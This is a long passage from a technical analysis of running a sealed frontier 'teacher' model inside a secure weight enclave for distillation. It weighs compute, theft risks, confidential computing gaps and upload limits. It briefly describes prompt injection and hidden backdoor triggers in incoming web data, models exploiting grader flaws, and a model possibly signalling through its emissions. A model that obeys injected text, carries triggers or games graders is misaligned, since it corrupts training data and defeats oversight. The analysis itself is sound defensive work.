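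The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, so a student with unlimited size and data would match the teacher. But the rest of the penalty grows as the teacher's loss falls. Beyond some point, a stronger teacher raises the penalty by more than it lowers the teacher's loss, and the student gets worse.

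Researchers call this the capacity gap. In the experiments, the teacher's size mattered only through its effect on the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for longer works as well as a larger one with the same loss. The best teacher for a larger student is also stronger than the best teacher for a smaller one.

Busbridge and colleagues then compared distillation with ordinary training using the same amount of computing. If the developer had to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training always gave the better student. In that case the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student, because scoring with a large one took so much computing. If the teacher already existed, distillation gave the better student, but only up to a certain training budget.

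In the worked example, the student's training and the teacher's scoring together take 1.04 × 10^25 operations. The same computing could train the student alone on 87 trillion tokens, more than four times the example's 20 trillion. A developer with that much good text might do as well without soft targets. Even at 20 trillion tokens, the student trains on 1,000 tokens for each active parameter, compared with about 20 under the usual rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. Soft targets tend to help least in training runs this long.

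The worked example is far outside the range of the experiments, though, and evidence from practice is mixed. Busbridge and colleagues cite several model families, including Google's Gemma and Gemini, in which distillation during pretraining produced better models than ordinary training, but they also cite one study that found the opposite. Their own experiments used only soft targets on existing text, so the results don't apply to worked solutions or on-policy distillation.

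The developer could reduce the computing by using a middle-sized teacher for most of the scoring. A model with 60 billion active parameters could score all 20 trillion tokens in 2.4 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of what the sealed teacher would need. It would also be closer to the student in ability. The sealed teacher could help train this intermediate model on a smaller amount of carefully chosen text. If the developer could tolerate the theft of the intermediate model, as in Redwood Research's scheme, it could run that model outside the enclave, and the sealed teacher would never have to read the full pretraining text.

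### How much text the teacher has to write itself

Some developers train on trillions of synthetic tokens. *Eating the Rainbow*, a paper from the training-data company DatologyAI, describes a 20-trillion-token collection that the company built for the American developer Arcee, more than half of it synthetic. If the sealed teacher wrote 10 trillion tokens, it would need about 10,300 accelerators for 90 days, nearly half as many as its own training required.

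The teacher almost certainly doesn't have to do the rewriting. Niklaus and colleagues found almost no benefit from using models larger than a billion parameters for it. With their best formats and a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they wrote FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 GPU-hours. By their comparison, REWIRE used a 70-billion-parameter model and 24 times as many GPU-hours to produce less text, and small models trained on that text scored lower than those trained on FinePhrase. The worked example's teacher would need about a million GPU-hours to write FinePhrase. At FinePhrase's speed, the 1.7-billion-parameter model could write 10 trillion tokens in 90 days on about 140 accelerators.

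The whole study used little computing by the standards of large developers. Hugging Face, where most of the researchers work, puts the total at 12.7 GPU-years for 90 experiments and over a trillion tokens. That equals about 50 GPUs running for 90 days. The smallest experiment took 8 GPU-days, and the largest, which used a model with 27 billion parameters, took more than 15 GPU-months.

REWIRE argued that turning poor web pages into good training text requires a large model. Niklaus and colleagues tested this with models of 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, on both good and poor pages, and found no consistent advantage for the larger one.

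They also have a partial explanation for why a more capable writer doesn't help, which is that variety seems to matter more than polish in pretraining text. They asked two models of similar size, Qwen3 and SmolLM2, to turn pages into math problems. Qwen3 followed the instructions perfectly, while only 68 percent of SmolLM2's outputs had complete solutions. Yet students learned more from SmolLM2's text. Qwen3's outputs were repetitive, with 115 out of 1,000 starting with the same words, compared with three for SmolLM2's most common opening.

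Other studies broadly agree. *BeyondWeb* (2025), also from DatologyAI, found that the quality of the rewriting model didn't predict the quality of its text. In its summary, DatologyAI reports that increasing the rewriting model from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters brought gains, which began to level off at 8 billion. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found that larger models don't necessarily write better pretraining text. It also found that the best share of rewritten text was around 30 percent, which limits how much rewritten text a developer would want from any source.

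But these findings are mainly about plain rewriting. Niklaus and colleagues tested their students on standard English benchmarks, which don't include difficult reasoning or long agent tasks. A strong teacher helps most on those tasks, and a one-billion-parameter rewriting model could not have written R1's worked solutions.

The amounts needed for this kind of text are much smaller. The worked example's teacher could write 40 billion tokens, the size of NVIDIA's mix for its specialist model, in 90 days with about 40 accelerators. More text also helps only up to a point. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* describes a system that combines ideas from several documents to create new math text. The gains from adding more of it began to shrink near 300 billion tokens, and a student with 8 billion parameters performed best at a trillion.

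A developer could therefore use a small model for the bulk rewriting and reserve the sealed teacher for worked solutions, grading and on-policy distillation. With the volumes assumed above, those three jobs would need about 800 accelerators for 90 days, roughly as many as training the student would need. Adding soft targets for all the pretraining text would raise the total to about 3,400 accelerators.

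### Compared with serving the public

Public demand for AI models is much larger than any of these teaching jobs. Businesses send requests to Google's models through its API, which connects their software to the models. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October that this traffic had risen 40 percent in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. Google's *Q4 earnings call* gave a figure of just over 10 billion a minute for the end of 2025. At the October rate, the API processes 20 trillion tokens, the length of the student's entire training text, in about ten and a half hours.

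The API is only part of Google's demand. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives a figure of over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all of Google's AI products as of May 2026. The student's training text is 0.6 percent of that monthly total. OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute on its API in October 2025, not counting ChatGPT. That figure is more than a year old, and current API traffic is probably much higher.

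The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* objects that such totals mostly reflect computing effort and are a poor measure of how much people use the products. The criticism is fair, but this comparison is about computing effort. A more serious problem is that the totals combine models of very different sizes. Much of the traffic may go to small models, which need a fraction of the computing per token that the sealed teacher would.

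If the worked example's teacher were offered to the public and handled as many tokens as OpenAI's API did in October 2025, the number of accelerators it needed would depend on the share of tokens it wrote, which neither OpenAI nor Google discloses. A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post about limiting uploads, guessed 10 percent from the figures of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. With that share and the speeds assumed earlier, the teacher would need about 90,000 accelerators for reading and 80,000 for writing. The total is 55 times the 3,100 needed to score the student's text and write 500 billion tokens. At the volume of Google's API in October 2026, the teacher would need about 900,000 accelerators.

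These figures are upper bounds, because no company would send all its traffic to its largest model. Providers can also avoid repeated work when many requests begin with the same text, which reduces the computing needed for reading. But even large corrections would not close the gap. Serving would take fewer accelerators than teaching only if the teacher handled less than 2 percent of OpenAI's 2025 API volume. If the developer skipped the soft targets and needed only 800 accelerators for teaching, the break-even share would fall below half a percent.

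Serving also continues for as long as the model is on sale, and the provider needs spare machines for busy hours. A teaching job ends when its dataset is complete. A developer that releases a new student every few months would repeat some of the work, but it could reuse stored text and soft targets as long as the teacher stayed the same.

### Compared with AI research inside the company

Using the sealed teacher for the developer's own research could also take more computing than teaching. Copies of the model would act as agents that write code, plan experiments and analyze the results.

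Suppose the developer ran 10,000 copies of the worked example's teacher as research agents, each writing 50 tokens a second continuously. The writing would occupy 4,000 accelerators. If the agents also read nine tokens for every one they wrote, the ratio guessed for public traffic, the reading would occupy up to 4,500 more. The total of up to 8,500 is nearly three times the number needed to score the student's text and write 500 billion tokens. Research would need more accelerators than that teaching work at about 3,600 agents, and more than the smaller program without soft targets for pretraining at fewer than 1,000.

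Whether research would also use more computing than public serving depends on how many agents the company can use productively. To match the 170,000 accelerators in the OpenAI comparison, the company would have to run about 200,000 agents around the clock. If the largest model handled a more realistic share of public traffic, such as 5 percent, the number of agents needed would fall to 10,000.

Only part of a company's research computing would touch the sealed teacher's weights. Most experiments train or test other models, and in Thiergart and colleagues' layout, many of these experiments could run outside the weight enclave. But the agents would need the weights, as would further training of the teacher, safety tests on it and studies of its internal workings.

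How much teaching adds to the exposure therefore depends on what else the developer does with the model. Teaching adds modestly to the number of machines that hold the teacher's weights if thousands of research agents already run on it, but accounts for all of those machines if the developer would otherwise keep the model in storage.

Outsiders can't check these comparisons against a real company's records. Google and OpenAI publish total token volumes but don't break them down by model or by input and output. Neither publishes how much computing it devotes to training, research and serving, or how many tokens its own staff and research agents use. Technical reports often describe the kinds of text a teacher produced, and sometimes the amount, but they rarely say how many drafts the developer discarded or how much computing the teacher used.

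## Which machines, people and incoming data does the work expose the teacher to?

A teacher in cold storage is an encrypted file on disks that are switched off. Taking it out of storage gives attackers new routes to the weights through chips, staff, software and incoming data. Some of these routes exist from the first job, however small, and others grow with the amount of work. A model sold to the public is exposed through all of them, usually on a much larger scale.

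Weights are at some risk even in cold storage. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, warns that a thief could take an encrypted weight file and keep it until someone steals the key or breaks the encryption. That could take decades, whereas a thief who copies the weights from a working machine can use them at once.

### How many usable copies exist

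The weights have to be unencrypted while the teacher runs because, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, methods for computing on encrypted numbers are too immature for models of this size.

The worked example's 2 TB of weights would fill the memory of 25 H100 accelerators, and the text being processed also needs memory. If the developer splits the model across 64 accelerators at a time, each group of 64 holds a complete, unencrypted copy of the weights.

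| State | Accelerators | Unencrypted copies |
|---|---|---|
| Cold storage | 0 | 0 |
| Teaching, without soft targets for pretraining text | 800 | 13 |
| Teaching, with those soft targets | 3,400 | 53 |
| Public service at 5 percent of OpenAI's 2025 API volume | 8,500 | 130 |
| Public service at the full volume | 170,000 | 2,700 |

The developer could use fewer copies and take longer. A single group could finish the smaller teaching program in about three years instead of 90 days, but the total machine time would be the same.

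A thief needs only one copy of the weights, and how much risk each extra copy adds depends on the method of attack. A bribed technician or a hidden probe reaches one machine at a time, so every extra machine is another opportunity, although a probe on a single chip would capture only about 31 GB, or 1/64 of the file. A flaw in the chip's design or in the inference software exposes every copy in the same way, so the first copy brings most of the risk from that kind of attack.

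Working chips, unlike disks that are switched off, also give off radio waves and disturb the power supply, and a skilled attacker can extract information from both. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require shielded rooms, filtered power and shielded racks for machines that process protected weights. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The draft also raises the possibility that an advanced model could send messages by varying its own emissions.

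### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing protects data while a chip is working on it. The calculation runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the hardware whose memory even the server's operating system can't read. The hardware also turns off debugging tools inside the TEE and can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running.

In the design Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the encrypted weights sit in ordinary storage and a separate server holds the key. To obtain the weights, the TEE sends the key server an attestation and a temporary public key. If the attestation matches the approved code, the server encrypts the weight key so that only that TEE can decrypt it. An attacker who controls the rest of the machine, including the storage and the network, sees only encrypted data.

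For the riskiest models, the guide suggests keeping the key server offline and connecting it only when a machine has to decrypt the weights. This suits a sealed teacher that works in batches, because its operators can load the weights at the start of a job and then disconnect the key server. A public service would need the key far more often, because it restarts machines and adds new ones as demand changes. According to the guide, RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 are stricter, and the key must be created inside the TEE and stay there.

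### Gaps in current chips

Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial accelerators don't yet meet the SL5 requirements. Their example is Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after the H100's. It relies on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. The draft requires the accelerator to control both, so that a compromised server can't switch them off.

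Another objection in the draft is that commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from what they promise to stop. NVIDIA does promise to stop "basic" physical attacks, such as using a device to tap the wiring between a processor and its memory, and excludes only "sophisticated" ones (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

But NVIDIA's protection depends on processors from other companies. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that compromises encrypted data through a device attached to the memory wiring of modern servers. AMD ruled out a fix because it considers physical attacks out of scope (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), and Intel (2025) took the same position. A running model's weights sit mainly in the accelerator's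 own memory, which is much harder to tap, but the attack still weakens the security of the processor that Hopper and Blackwell systems rely on.

The links between accelerators are another gap in the protection, and a large teacher uses them constantly. In NVIDIA's protected mode, eight Hopper accelerators working together exchange data unencrypted. Blackwell accelerators encrypt this data, but Nertney and Mandakolathur describe protected groups of at most eight. Eight B200s, a common Blackwell model, have about 1.5 TB of memory in total, which is too little for the worked example's teacher.

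NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, deals with the size limit by protecting a whole rack as a single domain, which covers 72 accelerators, 36 processors and the links between them, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. NVIDIA also claims that its confidential computing runs at up to 98 percent of normal speed, so performance is no longer much of a reason to go without it. The company doesn't claim that the rack would withstand a sophisticated physical attack.

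Thiergart and colleagues found that current chips in general don't prevent composition attacks, in which an attacker runs a series of individually approved operations that together leak data. The draft suggests having the chip's built-in software enforce an approved order of operations, or allowing only larger blocks of code that engineers have checked as a whole. Whether either approach works for real workloads is still an open question. Teaching may be one of the easier cases, since scoring and writing text repeat the same few operations, while research on the model's internals continually requires new ones.

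In a sealed facility, guards and locked rooms can make up for some of these weaknesses, because TEE.fail and similar attacks require physical access to the machine. A developer that serves the public often rents machines in other companies' buildings. NVIDIA introduced a product for this arrangement in October. *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (界面新闻, 2026) describes it as a way for frontier developers to run sensitive work on dedicated servers at outside providers.

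Serving also tends to spread a model across different kinds of chips. The blogger elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and argues that weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data center that holds them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* on a proposal to restrict weights to approved machines, but the proposal's public demonstration used made-up evidence instead of real chips. The developer of a sealed teacher can choose to run it on one type of chip in one building.

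### Repairs and the people who make them

Accelerators break, and someone has to replace them. Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens. If one in ten needed hands-on work each year, the smaller teaching program would need about 20 repairs in 90 days and the larger one about 85. Public service at OpenAI's full 2025 volume would need about 4,200.

Each repair brings people close to machines that hold the weights. Under the draft's rules, only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter the secure area without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A supplier's technician needs a fully cleared escort throughout the visit, and the company must log everything the technician does. The company must repeat its background checks on fully cleared staff every 13 months.

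Operations on the weights themselves need approval from two people, at least one of them a weight custodian with the top clearance. The draft recommends enforcing this cryptographically, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. Two-person approval matters because private companies can't investigate their staff as thoroughly as governments can. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against state intelligence services and suggest that companies may need government help.

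The number of cleared staff grows more slowly than the number of machines. Even one group of accelerators needs people who can repair it and approve operations, and the same team could maintain a dozen groups. Staffing also depends on how quickly faults must be fixed. If a batch job loses a group, the others can keep running until a scheduled maintenance visit, while a public service needs staff at all hours. A live exchange with a student model falls between the two, because a long teacher outage stalls the student's training.

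Each replacement part also creates a chance for compromised hardware to get in. An attacker who alters a chip during manufacturing can install a back door that bypasses every other protection. Under the draft, companies should inspect critical hardware before use but need to test the security features of only a sample of accelerators, so a compromised one could be missed.

Much maintenance is remote. Most servers contain a small management computer that lets technicians control the whole machine over a network. Nertney and Mandakolathur say access to it could be "catastrophic" in the wrong hands. In protected mode, NVIDIA's accelerators report little more than the card's health to this computer. The mode also turns off the performance counters that engineers use to speed up software, because the readings can reveal what the chip is doing. Engineers could do that tuning outside the enclave,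 on a model with the same shape but random weights.

### Changes to the software

Only signed code may run in a weight enclave, including the small programs that carry out single steps of a calculation. This stops an intruder from running their own program to copy the weights, but it also makes the signing process a target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the system that builds the software "an extremely fruitful target", because malicious code added there would get a valid signature.

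Their main remedy is to have several parties build the program independently from the same source code and compare the results, which should be identical. The developer must also block the old version after every update. If the key server still accepts a retired program with a known flaw, an attacker can run that program and use the flaw to reach the weights.

This risk depends on how often the software changes and very little on how much text the teacher processes. One inference program can handle trillions of tokens without an update. Writing, grading and scoring can all use the same program, which takes in tokens and returns tokens or probabilities. In contrast, public products regularly gain new features and file types, and researchers need new code for new experiments. Teaching would therefore add few software changes in an enclave that researchers already use, but using a model in storage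 as a teacher would require setting up the whole process of testing and signing software.

### One building per enclave

The worked example's teacher easily fits the draft's rule of one facility per enclave, since even the larger program needs only 3,400 accelerators.

The rule makes more difference when the student trains somewhere else. If it trains at another site on the SL5 Network, the student's answers and the teacher's scores have to travel between buildings. The draft requires every such link to have two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues still list as an open question whether long-distance links can withstand state attackers at all.

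Operators have to carry any transfer above the upload limit on encrypted disks. This works well for batches, such as a finished set of worked solutions or soft targets for the student, because a delay of a few days does no harm. A speculative proposal in the draft is that some training across sites could exchange updates by disk once a day. Such a delay would be a problem for on-policy distillation.

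A student that trains outside the SL5 Network can learn from batches, but a live exchange with the teacher would break the air gap. The developer could copy the teacher into a second enclave next to the student, as long as that site meets the same standard. However, the developer would have to move the weights there and guard two buildings.

### Attacks carried by incoming data

A running teacher, unlike weights in storage, processes material that an attacker may have written or altered, such as web pages, problems, answers from student models and results from test computers.

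An attacker could use incoming data to exploit a bug in the software that reads it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that such a bug could let the attacker run code inside the TEE or extract its memory. Plain text is fairly safe because the developer could convert it to tokens outside the TEE and send in only a list of whole numbers, which a simple program can check. Images, video and documents need far more complicated software.

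Incoming data can also carry attacks on the model. A web page might contain instructions that the teacher follows as if they came from its operator, or a phrase that triggers hidden behavior planted during the teacher's own training. The possible harm depends on the job. If the teacher only scores text, the page can distort some probabilities, but the teacher can't take actions. If the teacher writes text, the page might cause it to produce corrupted training examples for the student. The danger is greatest in agent tasks, where the teacher issues commands. Teaching doesn't change the teacher's weights, so a poisoned document can't alter the teacher permanently, though it can harm the student.

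Incoming data can also carry commands to malicious code already inside. An air gap normally cuts such code off from the attacker, but a stream of outside documents partly restores the connection.

#### Why a fixed batch is safer

Thiergart and colleagues require all data from outside the SL5 Network to be held in a physically separate staging area. Automated detectors screen it there, and people review what the detectors flag, or at least a sample of it. Companies must also record which version of a detector screened which data, so they can rescan it when the detectors improve.

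Controls on incoming data work best when the data is complete before the teacher runs. Operators can then scan a batch several times, keep an exact record of what went in and close the inbound connection during the job. An attacker has to prepare everything in advance and gets no replies. In a live exchange, someone who controls the student's machines can send an input, study the teacher's scores and adjust the next attempt. Inputs that exploit the scoring can also arise without an attacker, as when NVIDIA's models learned to exploit flaws in their graders.

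The size of the batch limits how carefully people can check it. At two minutes per problem, one person could read the roughly 95,000 math problems in NVIDIA's set in about a year and a half. The student's 20 trillion tokens of pretraining text would fill about 20 billion pages of 1,000 tokens. If the detectors flagged one page in 10,000, one person would need more than 30 years to read the two million flagged pages at the same pace. At Reflection AI's rate of 4,096 answers per step, a thousand steps of on-policy distillation would produce about four million student answers, and training would stall if it had to wait for a person to read them.

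Screening doesn't solve the problem, even for a small batch. According to the draft, the best available defenses "are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries," and reliable detection will take research breakthroughs. A skilled attacker can disguise a trigger as an ordinary sentence, which a human reader would also miss. With a batch, though, the attacker gets fewer attempts and learns less from each one.

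Anyone can send a public model whatever they like and see the reply within seconds. Attackers can try thousands of variations from many accounts, and the provider has no time to hold each request for inspection. A sealed teacher avoids this exposure, most completely if it works only in batches.

### Which risks depend on the amount of work

| Risk | When it begins | What increases it |
|---|---|---|
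| Theft through a flaw that all the machines share | When the weights are first decrypted | Time in use, more than the number of machines |
| Physical tampering with a machine | When the weights are first decrypted | The number of machines and how long they run |
| Dishonest staff or altered spare parts | When the facility opens | Repairs, replacements and staff with access |
| Malicious code with a valid signature | With the first software release | Software changes |
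| Attacks in incoming data | With the first outside input | More data, more file types, and live exchanges |

A developer that takes its model out of storage to have it write a few thousand worked solutions therefore faces every risk in the table and needs nearly the full set of guards, cleared staff and signed software. If the model already runs for research in the same enclave, the developer already needs these safeguards and faces most of the risks. Teaching then adds machine time, repairs and a larger supply of outside text. Bulk rewriting and pretraining soft targets would bring in by far the most unread text, which is another reason to leave them to a smaller model.

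## How much data has to leave the enclave, compared with the size of the weights?

The amount depends on what the teacher produces. In the worked example, a million worked solutions are about 1 percent of the size of the weights, while soft targets for all of the student's pretraining text are more than 2,500 times the size of the weights. This matters because an upload limit can stop even a thief who controls every computer in the enclave from copying the weights over the network, but the limit is practical only if the teacher's legitimate output fits under it.

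### The case for an upload limit

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2024 that a developer can make a model's weights harder to steal by capping the total data its inference servers can send out. Most secrets, such as source code or a dissident's emails, are small enough to leave a network in seconds, but a frontier model's weights are very large. If the cap is smaller than the weights, an attacker who controls the servers still can't get the whole model out through the cable. The cap is also simple to enforce compared with other defenses, because it only requires counting bits. Greenblatt suggests using several independent monitors, on a cable slow enough that the weights couldn't leave quickly even if the monitors failed.

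The scheme doesn't work if customers need more data than the cap allows, so Greenblatt estimated how much a company's best model would write over its lifetime:

1. Under the usual rule mentioned earlier, a developer trains on about 20 tokens per parameter.
2. In use, the model probably processes at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens as it saw in training, and perhaps fewer than it saw in training. If the company expected much more use than that, it would do better to spend more on training.
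3. Most of those tokens are prompts, which the model reads and nobody has to send back out.
4. The number of tokens the model writes may therefore be close to its number of parameters.

For example, suppose a model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, processed as many tokens in use, and wrote a tenth of them. It would write two tokens per parameter. At 2 bytes per token and one byte per parameter, the text would take up four times as much space as the weights. Greenblatt proposed compressing such text with a weaker model, and hoped for as little as 0.1 bits per token. In an early experiment with small open models, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures.

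Greenblatt also considered an extreme case in which a future GPT-6 had 100 TB of weights and wrote a short book for every person on Earth. The books would contain 800 trillion tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, they would compress to 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to break into the building to get the weights, and about a 60 percent chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful defense even without such a guarantee. Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, said the main source of uncertainty was the ratio of generated tokens to parameters.

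That ratio can still be unfavorable for a model sold through a public API. If the worked example's teacher handled 5 percent of OpenAI's 2025 API volume and a tenth of those tokens were output, it would produce about 86 GB of text a day, exceeding the size of its weights in a little over three weeks. A sealed teacher has an advantage because its developer decides in advance what it will write and can choose jobs with small outputs.

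When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Its security systems can also block traffic that looks like an attempt to copy the weights. The company expects to lower the limits until a thief would have great difficulty finishing the copy before someone noticed. Its announcement gives no figures for the limits.

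### What the draft SL5 standard assumes

Thiergart and colleagues require the cap in a control labeled SC-7(10). Hardware must limit the flow of data out of each weight enclave, so that the cap holds even if other defenses fail and nobody detects the theft. They assume that protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If a model isn't, the developer needs other controls. Their draft gives no figure for the cap, which developers are supposed to base on the size of the model and the attackers they expect.

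A simple relation shows why the assumption is so important:

time to copy the weights / time to deliver the outputs = size of the weights / size of the outputs

If the outputs are 1 percent of the size of the weights, a thief using the whole cap needs 100 times as long to copy out the weights as the developer needs to deliver the outputs, whatever the cap is. A lower cap gives more protection but slows delivery by the same factor. If the outputs are larger than the weights, the thief finishes first at any cap.

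Suppose the operators of the worked example want copying the weights to take a year. Dividing 2 TB by 365 days gives a cap of about 5.5 GB a day, or half a megabit per second, which is far slower than an ordinary home internet connection. Incoming data doesn't count toward the cap. The student's 20 trillion tokens of text, about 40 TB, could enter through a fast cable that physically carries data in only one direction.

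The table compares the size of the teacher's possible outputs with the size of the weights, counting text at 2 bytes per token. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 TB.

| What leaves the enclave | Size | Compared with the weights | Time at 5.5 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades for 100 million answers, 4 bytes each | 0.4 GB | 0.02% | 2 hours |
| A million worked solutions of 10,000 tokens | 20 GB | 1% | 4 days |
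| 500 billion tokens of text | 1 TB | 50% | 6 months |
| On-policy scores for a trillion tokens, one 2-byte number each | 2 TB | 100% | 1 year |
| On-policy scores for a trillion tokens, 32 entries of 4 bytes each | 128 TB | 64 times | 64 years |
| Soft targets for 20 trillion tokens, 64 entries of 4 bytes each | 5.1 PB | 2,560 times | Over 2,500 years |

Grades and worked solutions easily satisfy the assumption in SC-7(10). NVIDIA's 40-billion-token mix for its specialist model would also satisfy it easily, since the mix would come to 80 GB and take about two weeks to leave the enclave. Rejected drafts don't add to these totals if they stay inside, as Greenblatt also suggests for public models.

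Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the data further by removing the model's reasoning and sending only its final answer. This works for grades and rewritten text, but not for worked solutions, where the student learns from the reasoning.

The 500 billion tokens of text are a borderline case. The weights are only twice as large, which is hardly "substantially larger", and a developer that wanted the text within three months would need a cap high enough that the weights could leave in six. Ten trillion tokens of rewritten text would come to 20 TB, or ten times the size of the weights, but a small model can do that bulk rewriting outside the enclave.

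### Why soft targets are so large

Soft targets take up far more space than the teacher's weights, including in real projects. Peng, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, stored soft targets for 100 billion tokens from GLM-4-9B, a Chinese open model. Probabilities for the whole vocabulary would have filled 58.6 PB. The researchers kept only the most likely tokens that together held 95 percent of the probability, up to a maximum of 100. This cut the total to about 15 TB, or 150 bytes per token. The teacher's 9 billion parameters take up about 18 GB at 2 bytes each, so even the shortened soft targets were more than 800 times the size of the weights.

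The worked example's 4 bytes per entry is already compact. Of the 32 bits, 18 can identify any of 262,000 tokens, which leaves 14 for the probability. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) assume 6 bytes in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, and *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) uses 8 bytes and stores 600 entries per token. The example's 64 entries per token are within the range of 10 to 128 that Khanbayov and Kurban found in recent studies.

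Shorter lists can produce weaker students. Khanbayov and Kurban proved that when a developer keeps only the teacher's most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one, the student can't learn from the distillation loss how much probability belongs to the other tokens. In their experiment with Llama models, the teacher gave those other tokens 2.2 percent of the probability on average. A student trained on 256 entries per token gave them 7.8 percent, compared with 4.7 percent for a student trained on the full vocabulary. Adding the ordinary training loss reduced the error about fourfold. The practical harm was smaller than the effect of choosing a different teacher and student.

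Sampling the entries at random, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, saves much more space. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) tested this method, which Google also used for Gemma 3. Unlikely tokens appear occasionally, and over many positions the samples average out to the teacher's probabilities. The table shows the results for a student with 300 million parameters; lower loss is better.

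| Training method | Entries per token | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0 | 2.81 |
| Most likely tokens | 12 | 2.87 |
| Random sample | 2.4 on average | 2.77 |
| Random sample | 12 on average | 2.75 |
| Full probabilities | Whole vocabulary | 2.75 |

Training on 12 sampled tokens worked as well as training on the full probabilities, while training on the 12 most likely tokens was worse than having no teacher. Sampling also worked for a student with 3 billion parameters. Storing 12 entries per token at 3 bytes each would reduce the worked example's soft targets from 5.1 PB to 720 TB, which is still 360 times the size of the weights. An average of 2.4 entries per token would take 144 TB, or 72 times the size of the weights.

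The pretraining text is too long for any format to solve the problem. Even a single 2-byte number for each of its 20 trillion tokens would take up 40 TB, or 20 times the size of the weights. Soft targets become manageable only for much shorter texts. For the million worked solutions, which contain 10 billion tokens, soft targets at 36 bytes per token would total 360 GB and take about two months to leave the enclave. With 64 entries of 4 bytes each per token, they would be larger than the weights and take 15 months.

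The 5.1 PB of soft targets exceeds the upload cap, so it would have to leave on encrypted disks, filling about 170 drives of 30 TB each. A single drive could hold the weights 15 times over. The upload limit would not protect this route, so the developer would have to rely on guarding the drives and checking their contents, or avoid the transfer by training the student inside the enclave.

### Scores for on-policy distillation

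On-policy distillation can send out more or less data than the weights contain, depending on how much the teacher returns for each token. The trillion tokens in the table are the upper bound calculated earlier for a thousand steps at Reflection AI's scale. If the answers averaged 20,000 tokens, the student would write about 82 billion tokens in a thousand steps. One 2-byte score for each token would be 164 GB, or 8 percent of the size of the weights.

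This light version can produce good student models. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes using it to reproduce Qwen3's savings over reinforcement learning.

The cap also limits the speed of training. With answers of 20,000 tokens and one score per token, 5.5 GB a day allows about 33 training steps a day, so a thousand steps would take a month. If the teacher returned 32 entries of 4 bytes for each token, each step would take nearly two days, and a thousand steps would take more than five years.

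Sending hidden states, as *DeepSeek-V4* does, would be slower still. Each token's hidden state has 7,168 numbers, which take about 14,000 bytes at 2 bytes per number. For the same 82 billion tokens, that comes to almost 1.2 PB, or nearly 600 times the size of the weights. This method saves space inside an ordinary data center, but it would send too much data out of the enclave for an upload limit to be workable.

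### How far text can shrink

Compression shrinks text much more than soft targets. The most effective method is arithmetic coding with a copy of the same language model on each side of the boundary. Both copies predict the next token, and the sender transmits only enough information to identify the actual one. A token that the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so predictable tokens take very few.

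In the earlier example of pouring tea, suppose the teacher writes the text and both sides use the student to compress it. The student gives "cup" a probability of 0.50, so that word takes 1 bit. "Mug", at 0.20, takes 2.3 bits, and "lake", at 0.30, takes 1.7 bits. Weighted by how often the teacher writes each word, the average is 1.50 bits. Using the teacher itself to compress the text would bring the average down to 1.19 bits, which is the minimum. The difference of 0.31 bits is the distillation loss of 0.22 from the earlier example, converted into bits. A student that imitates the teacher better therefore compresses the teacher's text into fewer bits.

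In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to compress real chatbot conversations to 0.18 times their original size, counting roughly 2 bytes per token. Adding a small set of extra weights trained on the topic of the conversation halved this to 0.09. When software chose the topic from the user's prompt, the ratio was 0.10. Conventional compression programs reduced a similar collection to between 0.36 and 0.49 times its original size.

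These methods are lossless (the receiver recovers the exact text), so they suit any written training data. At a ratio of 0.09, the 500 billion tokens would shrink from 1 TB to 90 GB and leave the enclave in 16 days instead of six months. The million worked solutions would shrink to less than 2 GB and leave in about eight hours. Solutions may compress better than conversations. The same 7-billion-parameter model compressed Claude Opus's answers to competition math problems to 0.073 times their original size without topic-specific training.

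The computing needed is modest. At the speeds assumed for the worked example, a 7-billion-parameter model could compress the 500 billion tokens in 90 days on two or three accelerators. Decompression is slower because it recovers one token at a time, so finishing it in 90 days would take about 18 accelerators.

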